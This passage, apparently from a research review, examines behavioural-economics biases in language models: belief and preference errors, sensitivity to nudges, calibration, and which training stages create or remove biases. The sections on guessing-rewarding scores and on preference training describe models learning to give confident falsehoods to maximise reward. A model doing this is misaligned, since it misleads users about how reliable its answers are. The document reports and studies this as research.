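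People scored 96% although most of them did not have accurate beliefs. Only about half behaved like Bayesians who make random errors, and nearly half of those made errors often. Others gave too much weight to either the sample or the prior. In an earlier version of the paper, Mu and colleagues described the same data more favourably, writing that people on average closely resemble Bayesian decision makers.

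An inaccurate belief often does no harm in this test, because the participant only has to judge which urn is more likely. Someone who thinks A has a 20% chance in the example, instead of 41%, still correctly picks B. But suppose a correct guess of A paid $3 and a correct guess of B paid $1. Guessing A would then be worth 0.41 × $3 ≈ $1.24, and guessing B only $0.59. The same person would value A at $0.60 and B at $0.80, and wrongly choose B. Mu and colleagues prove that only accurate beliefs lead to the best choice for every possible set of payoffs.

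This is good evidence that a common belief error largely disappeared over three generations of models. However, the task is favourable to language models because it supplies every number, has one correct method, and contains no misleading description of a person or situation.

### Sixteen questions about beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models for both kinds of error. They used 16 questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences, most of them from classic psychology experiments. They tested a large advanced model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four families: GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They asked each model each question 100 times and classed every answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or other.

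One belief question is whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital has about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25, because small samples vary more. Many people expect no difference.

Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were rational on each of the ten belief questions. The same was true of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight questions each, Llama 3 70B on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across the four model families, the large advanced models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older models to answer a belief question rationally, and 24 points more likely than the smaller ones.

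On preference questions, the trend was the opposite. The large advanced models were about 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to give an answer classed as rational, and 33 points less likely than the smaller ones. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but they did not test this.

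Language models still made belief errors in a forecasting task. Bini and colleagues generated series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, for example, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to forecast too high a number because they treat the series as more persistent than it is. The smaller models made the same mistake. The large models were about right when forecasting one step ahead, but they made the mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, or one step ahead with the general equation for the series in the prompt. Seeing the equation made no difference to people in the original experiment.

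### Which preference answers are errors

The six preference questions appear below with the share of human-like answers from each family's large advanced model.

| Human-like answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After receiving $1,000, take another $500 for certain over an even chance of $1,000; after receiving $2,000, take an even chance of losing $1,000 over losing $500 for certain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
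| Turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Prefer a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to $5, but lose $5 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
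| Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Some of these answers are compatible with expected utility. An agent that turns down the $110 bet may be cautious. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth W, it turns the bet down when (W + 110)(W − 100) is less than W², which is true whenever W is less than $1,100. Turning the bet down at *every* level of wealth would be harder to defend. For a risk-averse agent, it implies that an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value each time the agent becomes $210 richer. After gaining $21,000, the agent would value a dollar less than a ten-thousandth as much as before. But the question covers only one bet and doesn't specify the agent's wealth, so refusing is consistent with expected utility.

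Each of the four possible pairs of answers to the lottery question also fits some utility function. For example, an agent whose utility function curves one way for gains and the other way for losses can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. So Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't violate expected utility, even though their answers were classed as "other" every time.

The waiting question involves four different outcomes, each an amount of money on a particular date, and the four axioms let an agent assign any utilities to them. The answers become a problem only if the agent changes its mind when the thirtieth day arrives, which can't happen when a language model answers both parts in one prompt.

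The first question does test consistency. In both parts, the certain option leaves the agent with $1,500, and the gamble leaves it with $1,000 or $2,000. If only the final amount matters, an agent that strictly prefers one option must choose it both times. Bini and colleagues classify an agent as rational only if it takes the certain option both times. They classify one that gambles both times as "other", although its choices are just as consistent.

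The two options are also worth the same on average, so an agent that cares only about the average could choose either. The test with the unknown urn has the same weakness. An agent that thinks red and black are equally likely in that urn has no reason to prefer either urn, and could pick the known one for both colours. A slightly larger prize for the unknown urn would remove this indifference. If it paid $21 instead of $20, such an agent would bet on it for both colours, while an agent that disliked the uncertainty might not.

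The calculator question is the clearest case. The shopper is also buying a jacket, and the two items cost $140 together in both versions. Either way, the drive takes five minutes and saves $5, so a shopper who cares only about time and money has no reason to treat the versions differently.

This leaves three questions on which the human-like answer is, or may well be, a preference error. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave that answer on all three, and the other two models usually gave it on two. So these models had inconsistent preferences, if the indifferent answers are set aside. The trend between generations is less certain, because the calculation pools all six questions. A newer model that turned down more small bets would count as less rational even if it had only become more cautious.

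Bini and colleagues also showed models charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart were good ones. The larger models responded more positively to such days than the smaller ones did, which Bini and colleagues treat as further evidence of human-like preferences. But in the regressions, the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in these stocks, and the larger ones showed almost no effect. Among the larger models, only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more, as people do. An investor may also favor these stocks out of a belief that they will keep rising, which would make this an error of belief rather than a preference.

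### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points (only weakly significant) on belief questions. Telling the model to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions.

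On the first three preference questions, giving the models a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve their answers. Giving them a summary of the biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, with an instruction to avoid those biases, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. The summary may have made the models more likely to reproduce the errors it described.

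These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are evidence about how biases changed over a few years of development but a poor guide to current systems. Bini and colleagues published the results as a working paper without peer review.

### A guessing game

*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues with somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. In one version of the game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to half the average wins. If all players reason this through and expect the others to do the same, they all pick 0. People picked about 27 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00. Larger Llama models generally came closer to 0 than smaller ones.

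A guess closer to 0 is not always better. In a large group of people whose guesses average 27, the winning number is about 13.5. Claude's average guess would have done well in such a group, while Llama's would have done badly even though it is closer to what ideal players would choose. Against human players, Llama's guess would be a belief error about its opponents.

In a two-player version of the game where the target is two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so picking 0 cannot lose. If the players pick 10 and 40, for example, the target is about 16.7, which is closer to 10. The models picked low numbers, but none of their explanations correctly identified this simple reason.

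### AI agents and nudges

A *nudge* steers people towards one option by changing how the options appear, without removing the others. For example, an online shop uses a nudge when it marks one delivery option as the default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested whether nudges affect AI agents more than people in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*.

In their game, the agent chooses one of several baskets. Each basket contains between 0 and 10 of each prize, but these numbers are hidden, and the agent must give up points, usually 2, to see each one. If there are two prizes, worth 19 and 11 points each, a basket with eight of the first and three of the second is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points. An agent that uncovered three numbers before choosing it would score 179. Picking a basket at random earns 150 on average.

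Cherep and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 300 to 340 games for each kind of nudge and each of three styles of prompt. They compared the results with data from people who played the same game in a 2023 study by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths.

- **Defaults.** Without a nudge, people chose the basket in question 51% of the time. When the game offered it as the default, they chose it 88% of the time. Seven models accepted the default significantly more often, between 94% and 100% of the time.
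- **Suggestions.** People accepted a randomly suggested basket 35% of the time at the start of a game and 25% of the time after they had made a first choice. Eight models accepted early suggestions significantly more often. For late suggestions, many models accepted 42% to 77%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 13% and o3 Mini 7%.
- **Highlighting.** The game made one prize cheaper to check, at 1 point instead of 3. When that prize was not the most valuable one, people still checked it first 57% of the time. Eight models did so between 83% and 100% of the time.

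The stronger reasoning models o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or included examples of human play did not remove the extra sensitivity in other models.

Following a nudge can be a sensible choice. The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was usually a good one, and accepting it saved the points that searching would have used up. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, the four models that always accepted the default earned about 180 points, compared with 175 for people. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that accepting the default lowered the models' scores. They would have earned less if the game had started offering bad defaults.

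The other two nudges are also hard to judge. An agent that has already found a good basket has some reason to ignore a late suggestion. If the highlighted prize is worth 14 points and the best one 15, checking the highlighted one first is probably sensible because it costs less to check. But the value of the highlighted prize cannot have had much effect on models that checked it first nearly every time. People's choices are a useful comparison, but they don't determine which choice is correct.

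Cherep and colleagues also varied how much some models reasoned before each step. GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults at minimal effort, but at medium effort it accepted fewer than people did. Resource rationality would predict this if the bias came from a lack of computation. But in the default game, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. More reasoning also didn't always reduce bias, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often at medium effort than at low.

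The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *CogBias* (2026) is a more recent set of tests for four families of bias. It found systematic biases and partly reduced them, but it does not yet cover reasoning models.

### Memorised questions

Many of the questions in these tests are famous and may have appeared in a model's training data along with their answers. Accounts of the hospital question explain that the smaller hospital is the correct answer, while accounts of the preference questions mostly describe what people choose. A model that memorized more of this material could therefore look more rational about beliefs and more human in its preferences, which is the pattern Bini and colleagues found.

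Memorization can't be the whole explanation. The forecasting task used newly generated series, and the large models still forecast the next value well. The urn test used many combinations of numbers, so GPT-4o had to calculate the answers, although it could have learned the method from textbooks. The guessing game suggests memorization more strongly, because its standard solution is famous and the models missed the much less famous reason for picking 0 in the two-player version.

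Researchers can check whether a model has memorised an answer by changing the question so that the answer becomes wrong. For example, they could ask which hospital has more days on which between 40% and 60% of the babies are boys. The correct answer is now the larger hospital, since its daily share of boys stays closer to half. A model that can reason about sampling should answer both versions correctly, while one that has memorised the original answer will probably name the smaller hospital both times.

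### Wording and answer format

A prompt's wording can affect the result more than the choice of model. The summary of human biases, for instance, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points, more than the gap between older and newer models on preference questions.

The format of the answer may matter too. Bini and colleagues asked for the choice first, and then for a confidence level, a short explanation and a statement of whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical. Conversational models write their answers in order, so they had to choose before writing out any calculation, whereas the models in the urn test wrote out their steps. In Bini and colleagues' study, the models that called their reasoning analytical gave rational answers more often, but they said this after choosing, so it is weak evidence of how they chose.

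The belief and preference questions used the same format, so the format can't easily explain why the two trends went in opposite directions. It could still make the models look more biased than they would be in ordinary use.

### Repeated runs and human populations

Bini and colleagues treated each run of a model as a separate participant. However, in 18 of the 24 combinations of a large advanced model and a preference question, all 100 runs fell into the same category, and people hardly ever agree so completely. Repeating a question shows how reliably a model answers that exact wording, but it adds little evidence about other questions or other models.

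When the answers do vary, the variation depends partly on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For a one-word answer, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "accept" 75% of the time and "reject" 25% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would accept 90% of the time at 0.5, the setting Bini and colleagues used, and 99.6% of the time at 0.2.

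Cherep and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 for the models that allow it, which could explain part of the gap between people's 88% acceptance of defaults and some models' 100%. But a low temperature would also make a model reject bad defaults more reliably if it could recognise them, so the models that accepted every default evidently made little distinction between good and bad ones.

Averages can also hide inconsistency. Suppose half of a group makes the cautious pair of Allais choices, A and C, and the other half the bold pair, B and D. Each option gets half the votes, and everyone is consistent. A model that picks at random in both choices produces the same averages, but half of its pairs are inconsistent. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by comparing both choices from the same person or the same model run. Bini and colleagues did this by putting both parts of a question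 in one prompt.

Ranking the model as a single participant among people is a fairer comparison. In the urn test, GPT-4o scored 99%, well above the human average, but the best human participants also scored nearly 100%.

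## Which stages of training add or remove biases

Researchers can find out which stage of training causes a bias by testing one model before and after a stage, or by changing one stage and keeping the others the same.

Most language models go through some or all of these stages:

- *Pretraining* adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, most of it by people.
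- *Instruction tuning* has the model imitate a smaller set of example requests and answers.
- *Preference training* rewards answers that human raters like, or that a program predicts they would like. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- *Reinforcement learning on checkable problems* rewards answers that a program can confirm are right, mostly in mathematics and coding. Developers use it to make reasoning models.

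### Predicting human text

In pretraining, the model's penalty for each piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. Suppose the collection contains many accounts of people facing the two Allais choices, and 70% of those who took A went on to take D. A model that expects D with 90% probability has an average penalty of

−(0.7 log 0.9 + 0.3 log 0.1) ≈ 0.76.

If the model assigns D a 70% probability, its average loss falls to 0.61, the lowest possible. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to reproduce the inconsistent pair of choices as often as people do.

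The same arithmetic tends to make pretrained models well *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce its penalty, so training should remove most of the mismatch. They cite results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Pretraining therefore corrects a model's mistaken beliefs about what comes next in a text, but it can't correct a mistake that most writers share.

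A calibrated model can still make many false statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but whether it does so depends largely on later stages of training.

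### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three families of models before and after their later training. One of their tests used two choices similar to Allais's:

- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the same as a 25% chance of facing the first, so under the independence axiom, anyone who takes the certain $3,000 must also take the 25% chance of $3,000. Many people instead switch to the chance of $4,000, a pattern called the *certainty effect*. The bias score is the share of answers that pick the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share that pick it when it has a 25% chance.

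The task in another test was to judge whether an argument was logically valid. People tend to accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe, such as "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent". Here the score is accuracy when the believability of the conclusion points to the right answer, minus accuracy on arguments about made-up things.

| Bias score | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
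|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

GPT-3, T5 and Mistral had only gone through pretraining. The others had also gone through instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003 had gone through preference training as well. Every score in the table is higher after the later training. A third test, which added an obviously inferior product to a choice between two others, gave mixed results.

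However, a bias score near zero doesn't show that a model is rational, because a model that ignores the question also scores zero. In the product test, for example, GPT-3 almost always picked the last option. Among the three GPT models in the table, those that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias. Instruction tuning may therefore have revealed an existing bias by making the models' answers depend on the questions.

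Mistral's results support this explanation. Itzhak and colleagues showed the pretrained model the format by adding a few unrelated example choices to the prompt, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned model's 0.29 without examples.

All of these models are now old. The study also tested an early GPT-4, then considered state of the art. With one example in the prompt, it scored 0.20 on the certainty effect, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003.

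### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested more directly where the biases come from. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that developers had used to tune them. They ran each combination three times with different random settings and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

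To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point. Tuned models were 1.18 apart on average if they shared a pretrained model and 1.33 apart if they didn't. The average distance was 1.24 for models that shared instruction data and 1.28 for those that didn't. Models that shared a pretrained model therefore had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on different data showed the same pattern.

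The direction of a bias also tended to stay the same when the two models were trained on each other's instruction data. With their original data, T5 had a certainty score of 0.17 and OLMo had −0.13. After the swap, T5's score mostly stayed positive and OLMo's mostly stayed negative.

The models group only weakly by pretrained model, though. On a standard measure of group separation, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design, so their pretraining text may not explain the whole difference between them. To save computation, the researchers used a more efficient tuning method and a reduced version of one dataset, which might have weakened the effect of the instruction data.

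The swap also can't detect an effect that both sets of instructions share. For example, the belief-bias score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 after each was tuned on its own instructions. If any ordinary instruction data would have raised the scores, comparing the two sets would show no difference, even though tuning caused the rise. The two studies are therefore compatible. Instruction tuning can make biases appear or grow, while the pretrained model has more influence on which biases they are.

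### Preference training and the pull of the original model

Preference training removes an error only if raters notice it and mark it down. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions from their pretraining text. But raters can reward errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the causes of overconfidence, because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

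Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to a hedged one unless they notice that the confident answer is wrong. If the confident answer is wrong 40% of the time and the rater catches 30% of the mistakes, the rater prefers the hedged answer in only 12% of comparisons. A model trained on these preferences learns to sound confident, although its confident answers are wrong 40% of the time.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't exploit flaws in the ratings. This leads to the same choice rule as for the agent that pays to change its habits, so the new odds between two answers are the original odds times

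exp(difference in reward / penalty weight).

Suppose the original model gives an inconsistent, human-like answer 90% of the time and a consistent one 10% of the time. If raters like both equally, the multiplier is 1 and these percentages don't change. If they rate the consistent answer 0.2 units higher and the penalty weight is 0.1, the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the share of consistent answers only to 45%. A difference of 0.5 units would raise the share to 94%.

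Raters who share a bias are unlikely to give biased answers lower ratings, so the penalty will tend to preserve the biases that people and pretrained models have in common. Dropping the penalty lets training change the model more, but it doesn't push the model toward consistent answers if the ratings don't. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports training without it and cites other recent work that did the same.

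### Choices between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models with conversational models on choices between gambles. They tested 20 language models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and put the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. All the questions came from three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
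|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The question either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and asked for either no explanation, one sentence of explanation or a mathematical explanation. These variations gave 324 questions per model, and they asked each question ten times.

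For each question, they calculated how often a model picked a given option. They then correlated these shares with the choices of an agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means the two moved together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.

For the leading companies' reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation with the payoff maximiser's choices was between 0.86 and 1. It was below 0.5 for their conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues selected the gambles on which people depart most from the payoff maximiser, which they say probably explains people's low figure. None of these models behaved much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

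The conversational models often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, whereas the reasoning models hardly ever did. This is the study's clearest evidence of inconsistency, because the order does not affect what either gamble pays. People were also much less sensitive to order than the conversational models.

### Stated odds and past payoffs

When judging the gambles from past payoffs, all seven models from the leading companies moved away from the payoff maximiser and became more like people. People moved closer to the payoff maximiser. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, while the conversational models changed a lot. Most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models also changed a lot, so training for reasoning did not by itself prevent this shift.

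A history also gives less information than the odds do. In pair 3, about 41% of independent 20-payoff histories would make option A look better on average, although B is better, so even a perfect reasoner could pick the worse option. But all the models faced the same kinds of history, so this can't explain why conversational models changed more than the leading reasoning models.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice "plus" an explanation and did not test whether explaining first would change the result. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer even when they aren't asked to explain, which may account for part of their advantage. A conversational model can't do this when it has to reply with a single letter.

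### Cautious agents that look irrational

Ge and colleagues compare every choice with that of a risk-neutral agent, which maximises its average payoff. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings satisfies every rationality axiom, yet it disagrees with the risk-neutral agent on two of the three pairs. In pair 2, option A gives it an expected utility of 0.8 × √5,000 ≈ 56.6, and the certain 3,500 gives it √3,500 ≈ 59.2, so it chooses B. It also chooses B in the other two pairs.

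Their measure of whether a choice depends on gains or losses has a similar problem. An agent scores as perfectly consistent if it takes one option when the amounts are gains and the other when they are losses. An agent cautious enough to take the certain gain of 3,500 in pair 2 will also accept the certain loss of 3,500 in the loss version, because that loss is both safer and smaller on average than an 80% chance of losing 5,000. A single utility function can explain both choices, but the agent gets the lowest possible score on this pair.

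Ge and colleagues were surprised that people's choices depended less than those of conversational models on whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Their scoring may be part of the reason. Someone who takes a certain gain but gambles to avoid a certain loss gets a perfect score, even though Kahneman and Tversky made this pattern famous as a departure from standard theory.

The results therefore show that reasoning models usually calculate average payoffs and act on them. This behaviour is consistent, but it reflects risk neutrality, which the prompt didn't specify. The study also can't show whether the models obey the independence axiom, because testing that requires both halves of an Allais-type problem, and Pairs 1 and 2 each resemble only one half.

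### The stage that makes a reasoning model

Some developers publish a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model, which allows a closer comparison. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula from psychology to each version's choices. The formula assigns a value to each gamble, and a model picks the more valuable one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value)).

Here β measures how reliably the model follows the values. With a difference in value of 0.01, for example, it would pick the better gamble 64% of the time if β were 57, and almost always if β were 1,000, the highest setting the researchers allowed. If β were 0.01, its choice would be close to a coin toss. These are the results for gambles with stated odds:

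| Model | Conversational, gains | Conversational, losses | Reasoning, gains | Reasoning, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more decisive in every case and closer to the payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. They advise against reading much into the formula's exact parameter values, because quite different values can fit the same choices.

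Ge and colleagues also tested versions of the Olmo models saved between training stages. After instruction tuning, the future reasoning model already had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable problems then changed its choices very little when the odds were stated. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two kinds of model may therefore arise during instruction tuning. If so, a model may learn to choose this way mainly by imitating examples, and rewards for correct answers may add little.

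The Olmo results also show that a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one. The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B began as a copy of the reasoning version, taken after that version's instruction tuning. Its developers then trained the copy further for conversation, and its choices became less consistent, with β falling to 309 for gains and 130 for losses.

The stages had different effects when the same reasoning model had to judge gambles from past payoffs. Its β was 22 for gains and 11 for losses after instruction tuning, and rose to 1,000 and 824 after preference training. This large rise suggests that different stages may affect different skills, but it occurred in one small model, and Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of preference training across the Olmo models.

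### Scores that reward guessing

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems normally gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is the best policy under this scoring, however unsure the model is.

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on any other question has a 10% chance of being right. If one model answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60, while the one that guesses scores about 64 but makes about 36 false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the case again in *Evaluating large language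 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and report that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models.

A model that guesses may correctly assign its answer a 10% chance of being right, and give it anyway because that maximises the expected score. This is a mistake from the user's point of view, but it doesn't require a belief error. More training on the same score would therefore strengthen the habit.

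Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the guess with a 10% chance earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The guesser in the example now scores 28, while the model that admits ignorance still scores 60. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

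### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If the answer is right it earns 1 − (1 − q)², and if it is wrong it earns −q². Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it reports 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it claims to be certain. With an honest report the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

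Some penalties on false confidence would encourage wrong answers. Suppose the penalty were instead minus the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome (its answer being right or being wrong). A model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

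The researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A smaller average gap means better calibration. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration gap, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration gap, other tasks |
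|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training reduced the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on the trained task only because the model got more answers right. On other tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, the gap grew. On all the tasks, the figures fit a model that always claims to be certain, which would have a gap of 0.37 if it were right 63% of the time. The model's stated confidence did no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

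The new reward nearly closed the gap on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy, but it closed only about half of the gap on other tasks. The model also became less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers in separate attempts at the same question. Such confidence exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

The pretrained Qwen model's gap of 0.53 is compatible with the finding that pretraining produces good calibration, because the two results measure confidence differently. Damani and colleagues measured the confidence that Qwen reported in words, whereas the other result concerned the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D. Pretraining directly adjusts those probabilities, but it trains a model much less on reporting how likely its own answers are to be right.

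GPT-4's probabilities for answer options became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, so training made one kind of belief less accurate. Kalai and colleagues explain that the later stages of training no longer reward accurate prediction of text.

### Knowing the best action without taking it

A model can also work out the best choice but not make it. Schmied and colleagues, whose Gemma 2 models explored too little before reinforcement learning, called this the *knowing–doing gap*. In the earlier example of an exploration bonus, a model with this fault might correctly calculate that the risky option scores 1.27 and the safe one 1.13, but still pick the safe one because it has given more reward so far.

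Pretraining and instruction tuning reward a model for reproducing text, including explanations of how to choose well, but not for the results of its own choices. Schmied and colleagues trained models by having them write out their reasoning, choose an action and receive a reward that depended on the action, so correct reasoning alone was not rewarded. After this training, the models explored more, though still too little, and the knowing–doing gap narrowed, meaning they less often worked out the right action and then chose a different one.

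## Consistent preferences on tests and behaviour in tasks

If a trained model has something like a utility function, its choices should be consistent with one another, and the same preferences should show in how it carries out tasks. Recent language models do fairly well on tests of this consistency, but there is much less evidence that the preferences they show on those tests guide their behaviour in tasks.

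### Purchases that conflict

Economists can test whether an agent has a utility function without knowing what it wants. They give it money to spend, change the prices, and look for purchases that conflict.

Suppose an agent has $9 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs $2 and the second $1, it buys four units of the first and one of the second. When the prices are swapped, it buys one unit of the first and four of the second. Each time, it spends $9 when the other bundle would have cost $6, so it seems to prefer a different bundle in each case. If the agent always wants more, no utility function explains both purchases.

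The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out conflicts like this one, including those that involve a chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if the set contains no such conflict.

The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the conflicts are. The analyst ignores any rejected bundle that would have cost more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons don't conflict. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1. In the example, each rejected bundle would have cost 6/9 of the money spent, so the conflict disappears when e falls to 2/3, which is the index. A trader could take the other third of the agent's spending by buying each bundle for $6 at the prices that make it cheaper and selling it to the agent for $9 at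 the other prices. The trader would make $6 on the agent's total spending of $18.

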